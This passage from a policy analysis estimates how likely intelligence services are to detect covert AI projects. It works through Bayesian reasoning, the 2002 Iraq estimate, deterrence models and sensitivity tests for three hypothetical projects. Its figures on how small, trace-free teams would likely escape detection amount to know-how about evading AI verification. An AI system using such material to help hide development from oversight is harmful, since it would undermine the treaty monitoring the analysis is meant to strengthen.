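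A government or treaty body could run a larger exercise for AI. It might place 20 small clusters, each with a volunteer team, among ordinary offices and universities, and give searchers a year to find them. If they found five, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 49%. If they found none, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. These intervals are wide, but they would come from projects of the right size, unlike nearly all the historical evidence.

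Such an exercise could test some of the methods in Scher's catalogue, including interviews with researchers and people close to them. The catalogue also includes sting operations, in which officers pose as the organisers of a covert project and try to recruit researchers or rent chips. Scher proposes these to catch offenders, but they would also show how often people report such approaches. If officers approached 200 researchers and 60 reported it to the authorities, the reporting rate would be 30%. Members of a real project would probably report it less often, because its organisers choose whom to approach and those who join have already decided not to report it.

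Searchers in an exercise also know there is something to find, so their success rate is closer to the chance of detection when a service is already paying attention. If they found 25% of the clusters and the analyst put the chance that a service was paying attention at 10%, the estimate for a real project would be 2.5%. Volunteers on a harmless project have little reason to defect, so even a large exercise would reveal little about the chance that a member of a real project would defect, as Pasechnik did.

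## Interpreting silence and false alarms

When intelligence services find nothing, or only ambiguous evidence, leaders still have to judge whether a secret project exists. The chance of detection determines how much either result should change their minds.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a certain country is running a secret AI project. A service then searches and finds nothing. If the search would have found a real project 15% of the time, the revised probability is

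0.10 × 0.85 ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

If the search would have found a real project 90% of the time, the probability that one exists falls to 1.1%. A minister might hear "we looked and found nothing" after either search, but the weaker search provides almost no evidence about whether a project exists.

| Probability before the search | Search finds 5% of real projects | 15% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
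| 1% | 0.95% | 0.85% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 49% | 46% | 33% | 9% |

Based on historical detections that didn't depend on physical traces, a small covert state project has a 4% to 13% chance of being detected within four years. At those rates, four years of silence would lower a 10% probability that such a project exists only to between 9.6% and 8.8%.

Repeating a weak search helps if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Fourteen independent searches, each with a 15% chance of finding an existing project, have about a 90% chance of finding it between them. But the method may be unable to detect some projects. If half of all projects have a 30% chance of being found in each search and the other half have none, a single search still succeeds 15% of the time on average. Fourteen failures would then lower a 10% prior probability that a project exists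 only to about 5%, and more searches of the same kind would barely change it.

People outside government also have to allow for detections that services keep secret. The CIA reportedly urged the Dutch authorities not to act against A. Q. Khan in the 1970s so that it could learn more about his contacts. According to Hansen, American and British intelligence later delayed action against his network for the same reason. If services find half of all secret projects but reveal only 30% of their finds, the public hears of 15%. In that case, a lack of public reports is much weaker evidence that no secret project exists than a lack of detections by the services.

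Missing evidence can occasionally make a secret project more likely. The Syrian reactor lacked the power lines and switching equipment that a power station would need, which counted against a peaceful purpose. But a weapons programme would need a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and analysts found none, so American agencies had only low confidence that the reactor was meant for weapons. In each case, the analysts had to consider which kind of project would have produced the missing evidence.

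### Screening many lawful teams

Under a treaty, an inspectorate might screen 100,000 small computing teams, of which five are illicit. If it caught half of the illicit teams and wrongly flagged one lawful team in a thousand, it would raise about 2.5 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

The alarm is still informative because an illicit team is 500 times as likely as a lawful one to set it off (50% against 0.1%). The 500 is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a project exists divided by its probability if none does. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, which here rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 40.

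Follow-up checks can do the rest. The figures below are invented:

| Stage | Share of illicit teams flagged | Share of lawful teams flagged | Illicit teams left | Lawful teams left | Chance that a flagged team is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50% | 0.1% | 2.5 | 100 | 2% |
| Interviews | 80% | 10% | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Search of premises and computers | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |

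If interviewing a team costs $20,000 and a search costs $300,000, the follow-up costs about $5.7 million, or $3 million for each project found. Searching all 100,000 teams would cost $30 billion. But each check clears some illicit teams by mistake, which lowers the overall chance of detection from 50% to 36%. In each round of screening, investigators would also question 100 lawful teams and search ten of them.

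The table assumes that the checks make errors independently of each other. But the screening system might flag a lawful team with a military contract because the team is secretive, and the team might then refuse to answer an interviewer's questions for the same reason. If interviewers suspected 60% of the flagged lawful teams instead of 10%, the chance that a suspected team was illicit would fall from 17% to 3%.

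As safeguards for these checks, Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview and that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. He also considers polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening, and argues that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Using a weak signal this way is reasonable for teams already under suspicion. If a test flagged 70% of illicit teams and 20% of lawful ones, flagging a team would raise the 2% to about 8%. Used as a first screen for all 100,000 teams, the same test would produce 20,000 false alarms.

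Intelligence services can resolve some alarms but not others. Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of declassified intelligence documents, contains examples of both. When the Soviet Union reported a suspected South African test site in August 1977, American satellites were photographing it by 12 August. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic that may have been a nuclear test. Government laboratories studied the satellite's signals and a disturbance in the upper atmosphere, but the event was still unexplained more than thirty years later. Analysts could not observe the flash again the way they could the test site. A tip about a small AI team may be just as hard to check if the team has moved or disbanded.

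### When there are several projects

A 90% chance of detection, the strictest standard level in nuclear safeguards, is much less reassuring if there are ten secret projects. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that a service misses at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, the service would need about a 99% chance of finding each.

The chance of missing at least one of the ten projects depends heavily on whether their chances of escaping are independent. If all ten would escape for the same reason, such as a new way of training AI that nobody knows to look for, the service finds either all of them or none, and the chance of missing any is only 10%. At the other extreme, exactly one project always escapes, so that chance is 100%. The average number missed is one in every case. That average may be the most useful figure for a danger that grows with the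 number of projects, but the chance of missing any is more important if a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Silence is also better evidence against many projects than against one. If ten projects existed and each had an independent 15% chance of detection, services would find none of them only 20% of the time, whereas they would miss a single project 85% of the time.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

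In a joint estimate in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies concluded with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive the programme since 1991.

*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, describes how the agencies went wrong. Because the agencies had failed to detect the scale of Iraq's programme before 1991, analysts were determined not to be surprised again. When inspections ended in 1998, they expected Saddam Hussein to take advantage, but by the end of 2000 they had seen no firm evidence that he had. In March 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, which could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium.

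The commission accepts that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, but criticises analysts for letting the suspicion become a presumption, so that they wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons. It says they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. The CIA also attributed the shortage of information partly to Iraq's skill at hiding things. The joint estimate expressed high confidence that the agencies were failing to detect parts of the weapons programmes.

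Under Bayes' rule, if finding something would raise the probability of a programme, finding nothing must lower it, because the average of the updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the starting probability. In the earlier example of a 90% search, there was a 9% chance of finding a project, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 91% chance of silence, which would lower it to 1.1%. The weighted average is the original 10%. If a government is good at concealment, silence is weaker evidence that it has no programme, but it still can't be evidence that it has one.

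Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections at about 500 sites. American intelligence had suggested around three dozen of the sites. The inspectors found nothing significant, and Hans Blix, who led the United Nations team, later said he and his colleagues had begun to have doubts by January 2003.

Suppose an analyst was 90% sure, before those results, that Iraq had active programmes. If the programmes existed and each of 36 suggested sites had an independent 10% chance of producing proof, the chance of finding none would be 2.3%, so the results should have lowered the analyst's confidence to 17%. If the analyst also thought it 50% likely that Iraq could defeat every inspection, confidence should have fallen only to 82%. Hansen cites a claim by George Tenet, the CIA director, that a sensitive source had described an elaborate Iraqi plan to deceive the inspectors.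 Anyone who trusted that source had a reason to give the inspections less weight, but not to ignore them.

Hansen criticises the analysts less harshly than the commission does. He considers their analysis of the nuclear programme "essentially correct", which is hard to reconcile with what the Iraq Survey Group found. But he faults them for not considering that Saddam might have wanted his neighbours and his own people to believe he had weapons. If so, a government without a programme had a motive to appear to have one. The truth would also have been hard to learn from an informant, since only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop work and destroy weapons.

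### What the aluminium tubes were worth as evidence

American agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges but disagreed about their purpose. The CIA thought centrifuges were the most likely use. An Army intelligence centre that specialised in conventional weapons agreed with the CIA because it judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. But the centre's analyst did not know that an Italian rocket used tubes of the same alloy and size. Iraq had copied that rocket and had told inspectors in 1996 that it used identical tubes. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, thought the tube walls were too thick for centrifuges and that rockets were a more likely use.

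The joint estimate did not resolve the dispute. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority over the objections of the Energy and State departments. The vote gave no extra weight to expertise and treated the agencies' views as independent, although the Army centre's opinion had made the CIA's analysts more confident.

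A likelihood ratio shows what the argument should have been about. The analyst needs two probabilities. One is the chance that Iraq would order such tubes for rockets, which it might do whether or not it had a centrifuge programme. The other is the chance that a revived centrifuge programme would order them for itself. If these are r and c, the likelihood ratio for a revived programme is

(1 − (1 − r) × (1 − c)) ÷ r

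The top line is the chance of seeing an order for either purpose if the programme exists, and the bottom line is the same chance if it doesn't. The table uses illustrative values and assumes the analyst gave a revived programme a 30% chance before learning of the tubes.

| View of the tubes | r (rockets) | c (centrifuges) | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor for rockets, good for centrifuges | 5% | 40% | 8.6 | 79% |
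| Good for both | 50% | 40% | 1.4 | 38% |
| Good for rockets, poor for centrifuges | 50% | 5% | 1.05 | 31% |

Most of the difference comes from r. Even if the CIA was right that the tubes suited centrifuges, the tubes were weak evidence of a programme unless they were unlikely to be for rockets. The agencies' agreement that the tubes could be used for centrifuges did not affect r, yet it led many analysts to think they had found evidence of a revived programme.

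The Wilson Center documents show that the Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still thought Iraq was reviving its programme. These views were consistent, because a likelihood ratio close to 1, as in the last row, meant that the judgement depended on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines. The department was wrong about the programme because that evidence was ambiguous too. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau judged the whole case too weak.

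Iraq's secretive buying methods had the same weakness as evidence. Iraq used front companies to buy the tubes, but also to buy ordinary goods it could have imported lawfully. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI chips by treating secretive buying as strong evidence of a secret project. If 40% of secret projects in a country would buy chips through a shell company, and 20% of buyers with no secret project do so to get around export controls, the use of a shell company has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

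Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. Nearly all the information the agencies had about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. *Case Study* warns that a stream of daily reports can seem to confirm a claim even when they all have the same source. Five reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 20% probability to 89% if they were independent, but only to 33% if they all repeated one person's story.

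### What a chance of detection deters

The chance of being caught can stop projects from starting, even if it is low. In the simplest model, someone gains G from a project that stays secret and loses L if a service detects it. With a chance of detection p, the project is worth starting only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. Detection therefore deters people when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

A researcher might see prison and the end of a career as 20 times as bad as the project's rewards would be good. Any chance of detection above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, would then deter them. A government might see success as twice as good as sanctions would be bad, so only a chance above 67% would deter it. A 15% chance of detection would deter the researcher but not the government.

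These ratios are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a difference in this direction. Scher thinks people who do banned research could go to prison, and that the work would become stigmatized and lose investors. A government can't go to prison, and it may hope for a military or economic advantage large enough to outweigh any sanctions. If the project succeeds before anyone finds it, the government may also be strong enough to escape punishment.

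A government can also shield its own researchers from the law, or punish those who refuse to take part. To counter this, Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites as precedent a 1973 order by the CIA's director telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration might encourage a few insiders to talk, but a leader who was secretly sponsoring a project could make the same declaration.

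For private projects, deterring individuals can also raise the chance of detection. If an organiser needs thirty people and half of those approached agree, thirty will refuse. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report is 26%. If fear of prison cuts the share who agree to 20%, 120 will refuse, and the chance of a report rises to 70%.

The model treats doubling the penalty as roughly interchangeable with doubling the chance of being caught, and people may not see it that way. Someone who believes the project will save the world may accept almost any risk. People's decisions also depend on how likely they think detection is, which could be far from the true chance. Scher says his guess of how far a ban would cut research effort is sensitive to how credible enforcement is.

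False alarms weaken deterrence, because the threat works only if obeying the rules makes punishment less likely. At a 15% chance of detection, the researcher in the example has an expected loss of 3 (15% of 20) and an expected gain of 0.85. If lawful researchers had a 12% chance of the same punishment, breaking the rules would add only three percentage points to the risk, or 0.6 to the expected loss. That is less than the expected gain, so the threat would no longer deter the researcher. Iraq was invaded even though it had ended its nuclear programme, which gives others less reason to comply.

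If two rival governments each have only a 15% chance of finding the other's project, neither can be confident that the other is keeping to an agreement. Each then has a stronger reason to start its own project, for fear of falling behind.

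## A complete worked estimate and how far to trust it

An analyst can put the historical rate, the adjustment for staff and the adjustment for chips into a single formula. Three imagined projects show how it works and where it becomes unreliable:

| Project | Staff | H100-equivalents | Duration | Share of detection routes still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private team | 10 | 8 | 3 years | 0.5 |
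| State team | 50 | 300 | 5 years | 0.7 |
| Large state programme | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 years | 1 |

The private team and the state team are low-infrastructure projects, and the large programme is included for comparison. The estimate for each is the chance that, before the project finishes, a well-equipped foreign service with no right to inspect will correctly conclude with at least 90% confidence that the project exists.

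### The combined formula

h = h₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^α × s

P = 1 − exp(−h × T)

The first line uses the earlier formula to scale a reference hazard h₀ from N₀ staff to N, with scaling exponent α. It then multiplies the result by the route share s, the fraction of the reference hazard that came through routes that could still expose this project. The second line converts this into P, the chance that a project lasting T years is detected.

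The historical table of weapons programmes gives a 9% chance of detection per year, but nobody knows how many undetected programmes are missing from it, so an analyst can't compute a corrected rate. The calculation below uses an illustrative rate of 7% a year for a programme with 5,000 staff. The table would give 7% if two or three programmes that each ran undetected for ten years were missing from it. The 5,000 is also a guess, because the known programmes ranged from dozens of people to hundreds of thousands, and several have no reliable staff figure.

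The route shares are also judgements, though physical evidence partly supports them. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how a data centre's visible features disappear as it shrinks. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, it needs large water-cooled chillers that look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that. Satellites are therefore unlikely to find the private team or the state team.

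Only three of the eight historical confirmations (Biopreparat, Iraq and Syria) could plausibly have happened without physical traces, which suggests a share of 0.375 for both small projects. The estimate uses 0.5 for the private team and 0.7 for the state team to allow for digital traces that older weapons programmes didn't leave. The state team's share is higher because foreign services already spy on many governments' officials and communications, but may never have heard of ten private researchers.

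The large programme has a share of 1, meaning it is as exposed as a typical programme in the historical table. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. They note that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce this much electricity, so a state might be able to generate the power in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding a facility of this size would be difficult but nobody can rule it out.

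### Results for the three projects

With α set to 0.5, the hazard depends on the square root of the staff ratio. The private team's ten people are 0.002 of the reference staff, and the square root of 0.002 is about 0.045. The calculations are:

- Private team: 0.07 × 0.045 × 0.5 = 0.0016 a year, or 0.0047 over three years, which gives a 0.5% chance of detection.
- State team: 0.07 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0049 a year, or 0.0245 over five years, which gives 2.4%.
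- Large programme: 0.07 × 0.447 × 1 = 0.031 a year, or 0.157 over five years, which gives 14.5%.

Other exponents give very different answers:

| Project | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private team | 0.02% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 10% |
| State team | 0.2% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 22% |
| Large programme | 7% | 14.5% | 21% | 30% |

The historical cases weakly suggest an exponent of about 0.25. The earlier estimate of 4% to 13% for a small state project over four years did not account for staff size, so it belongs in the α = 0 column.

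The accumulated hazard at α = 0 is the accumulated hazard at α = 1 multiplied by the ratio of the reference staff to the project's staff. That ratio is 500 for the private team, 100 for the state team and 5 for the large programme. Before doing any other work, an analyst can therefore see how much the choice of exponent will matter.

### A check against leak rates

Grimes's leak rates provide a separate check because he derived them from different cases, three American scandals. Multiplying the number of people by the number of years and the leak rate gives the expected number of leaks. The rate of Soviet spies at Los Alamos, about 800 per million people per year, is another comparison.

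| Project | Person-years | Grimes's lowest rate | Grimes's highest rate | Los Alamos spies | Combined formula, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private team | 30 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| State team | 250 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 18% | 2.4% |
| Large programme | 5,000 | 2% | 71% | 98% | 14.5% |

All three results from the combined formula fall between Grimes's two rates. This only weakly supports the results, because those rates differ by a factor of 60 and cover only exposure by insiders.

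The Los Alamos rate gives much higher figures. It can't be right for large programmes in general, since Biopreparat had over 30,000 staff and took fifteen years to confirm. But the 18% figure for the state team suggests that 2.4% could be far too low if a foreign service already knows where to look and some of the staff sympathise with its government.

### Which inputs matter most

The simplest way to find the most important input is to change one at a time and keep the others at their central values. As *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains, any change in the result must then come from the input that changed. The results for the state team are:

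| Input | Central value | Values tried | Chance of detection | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent | 0.5 | 1 to 0 | 0.2% to 22% | 89 |
| Reference hazard | 7% a year | 2% to 18% | 0.7% to 6.1% | 9 |
| Share of routes open | 0.7 | 0.125 to 1 | 0.4% to 3.4% | 8 |
| Reference staff | 5,000 | 30,000 to 1,000 | 1.0% to 5.3% | 5 |
| Duration | 5 years | 2 to 10 | 1.0% to 4.8% | 5 |
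| People who know | 50 | 25 to 150 | 1.7% to 4.2% | 2 |

The low reference hazard is based on eleven unknown programmes and bad luck in the sample. The high one is the top of the historical interval, with no unknown programmes. The lowest route share comes from counting only Biopreparat. For the number of people who know, the low end of the range leaves out staff who don't understand the work, and the high end includes former staff and officials.

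For the large programme, by contrast, the reference hazard matters most. Changing it moves the chance of detection between 4% and 33%, while changing the exponent moves it between 7% and 30%. Better historical research would therefore do the most to improve an estimate for a large programme. For the state team, it would help much less than evidence about how risk changes with staff size.

Analysts often draw results like these as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the widest at the top. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) warns that such diagrams can't detect nonlinear relationships. The exponent's bar would run from 0.2% to 22% without showing that lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 adds only 2 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds 19.

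Changing one input at a time also misses interactions between inputs, as *sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for sensitivity analysis, points out. In the combined formula, the reference staff and the exponent interact strongly. At an exponent of 0, the reference staff does not affect the state team's result, but at an exponent of 1, lowering it from 30,000 to 1,000 raises the chance of detection thirtyfold, from 0.04% to 1.2%. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of published studies, concludes that the one-at-a-time method systematically underestimates uncertainty.

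Varying three inputs together, with exponents of 0, 0.5 and 1, reference hazards of 2%, 7% and 18%, and route shares of 0.125, 0.7 and 1, gives 27 combinations. For the state team, the chance of detection ranges from 0.01% to 59%. Leaving out the three lowest and three highest results narrows the range to between 0.1% and 22%. The exponent accounts for 68% of the variation in the accumulated hazard, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the other two inputs for about 16% each.

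The 27 results have a median of 1.1% and an average of 8%. If the analyst thinks the combinations are equally likely, the average is the correct single probability. Nearly nine-tenths of that average comes from the combinations with an exponent of 0. If those get 10% of the weight and the other two exponents share the rest equally, the average falls to 3.4%.

### Errors in the formula itself

Trying different inputs can't reveal a mistake in the formula's structure. The combined formula multiplies the whole hazard, including the part from physical traces, by the staff factor. For the large programme, this amounts to assuming that satellites are less likely to notice a 130-megawatt data centre if fewer people work there.

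Scaling only the human part makes more sense. If five-eighths of the reference hazard comes from physical traces and doesn't depend on staff, the large programme's chance of detection rises from 14.5% to 24%. If the two small projects leave no physical traces and get no extra allowance for digital ones, their chances fall to 0.4% for the private team and 1.3% for the state team. The large programme is then about 19 times as likely to be detected as the state team, compared with only six times under the combined formula.

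Some human risks don't depend on staff size either. In the earlier model with a fixed risk of 1% a year from routes such as a penetrated ministry, the state team's chance of detection is 5%. The private team has no ministry behind it, so an analyst would need another reason to give it a fixed risk.

The formula is also memoryless, meaning that a project that has stayed hidden for four years has the same risk of detection in the fifth year as it had in the first. Grimes states the same assumption for his model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The assumption is doubtful for the large programme, because a service is most likely to notice a data centre during construction. Spreading the risk evenly over five years would then understate the chance of an early warning.

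### Reporting the result

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is a good example of how to report a hidden quantity, because readers can see which part of the estimate comes from documents and which part comes from judgement. It estimates how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adds an allowance for undetected smuggling and gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

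Documented cases keep the bottom of Epoch AI's interval well above zero. The chance of detecting a small AI project has no such floor, because there are no documented cases, so a report has to be even clearer about its assumptions. For the state team, it might read:

This estimate is for a state that secretly assigns 50 people and 300 H100-equivalents to an AI project for five years, with no treaty that lets foreigners inspect. A well-equipped foreign service has about an 8% chance of detecting the project before it ends, where detecting means correctly concluding with at least 90% confidence that it exists. Plausible inputs give results from 0.1% to 22%. The estimate uses an illustrative detection hazard of 2% to 18% a year, based on secret weapons programmes. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much a smaller staff lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. If staff size almost certainly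 matters, the best single figure is closer to 3%. If the service already has a source in the sponsoring ministry, the chance could be much higher.

The analyst shouldn't decide whether an 8% chance is good enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

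A wide range is also easy to misuse. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) notes that people can use uncertainty strategically. A supporter of an AI treaty could quote the 22% from this report, and an opponent could quote the 0.1%. Explaining what would have to be true for each end of the range makes this harder. For example, the 22% is correct only if a team of 50 is as easy to find as a programme of 5,000.

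### Signs of a bad estimate

A reader can often spot a poor estimate without redoing the calculation. These mistakes have large effects even in the simple examples here:

- It gives a single figure with no interval. "2.4%" for the state team looks precise, but changing three inputs within plausible limits can turn it into 0.1% or 22%.
- It counts a detection channel twice. The reference hazard already includes human sources, so adding a separate 5% for them would raise the state team's 2.4% to 7.3%. The opposite error is just as easy. Large weapons programmes had more conspicuous buildings as well as more staff, so an exponent estimated from them already includes part of the effect of buildings. Applying a route share on top of it may remove that effect twice.
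- It uses a base rate from found cases only. Counting only the programmes that foreign services confirmed gives 15% a year, which would nearly double the large programme's chance of detection, from 14.5% to 28%. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, describes a similar error in organisations that underestimate how many spies they employ because the best ones may never be found.
- It leaves out the deadline. With the same hazard, the state team's chance of detection is 0.5% within one year, 2.4% within five and 9% within twenty. Daley asks of any monitoring system whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. If leaders need a year to respond, the figure for a five-year project falls to 1.9%.
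- It doesn't define detection. Counting the first correct suspicion instead of a confident conclusion would raise the state team's figure from 2.4% to about 6%.

### When to give a bound instead of a number

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* suggests that some modellers avoid a proper uncertainty analysis because it may show that their result is too uncertain to use. *sensobol* mentions the "destructive honesty" of such analyses. An analyst who finds that an estimate is too uncertain to use should report that, and may do better not to give a single figure.

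The private team is one such case. Its estimated chance of detection varies by a factor of nearly 500 depending on the exponent alone, so any single figure would mainly reflect the analyst's choice of exponent. No programme in the historical table had so few people, and the team has no government whose communications a service might already be reading. An analyst should also withhold a number if the answer depends on powers that no service has ever used, such as random searches of small computing clusters.

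An upper bound on the private team's chance of detection is still informative. If the reference hazard is 18% a year, staff size makes no difference and every historical route to detection remains open, the chance of detection within three years is 42%. Services are therefore more likely to miss the team than to find it, unless they are better at finding ten private researchers than the most optimistic reading of their record against weapons programmes suggests. The bound doesn't cover a treaty with large rewards for informants, or a team as careless as Aum Shinrikyo.

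Some decisions don't need a more precise estimate. In the earlier example of deterrence, a government that valued success twice as much as it feared sanctions would go ahead unless the chance of detection exceeded 67%. On the same optimistic assumptions, the state team's chance of detection is 59% whatever the exponent is, so the threat of detection wouldn't stop this government. The researcher in that example would give up if the chance of detection exceeded 4.8%. For the private team, that chance is 0.5% with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% with an exponent of 0, so the analyst can't say whether the threat of detection would deter the researcher.

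*How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit would help someone worried about a secret project with several million chips, but it is too loose to rule out any of the three projects here, because even the large programme would need only about a tenth of the missing chips.
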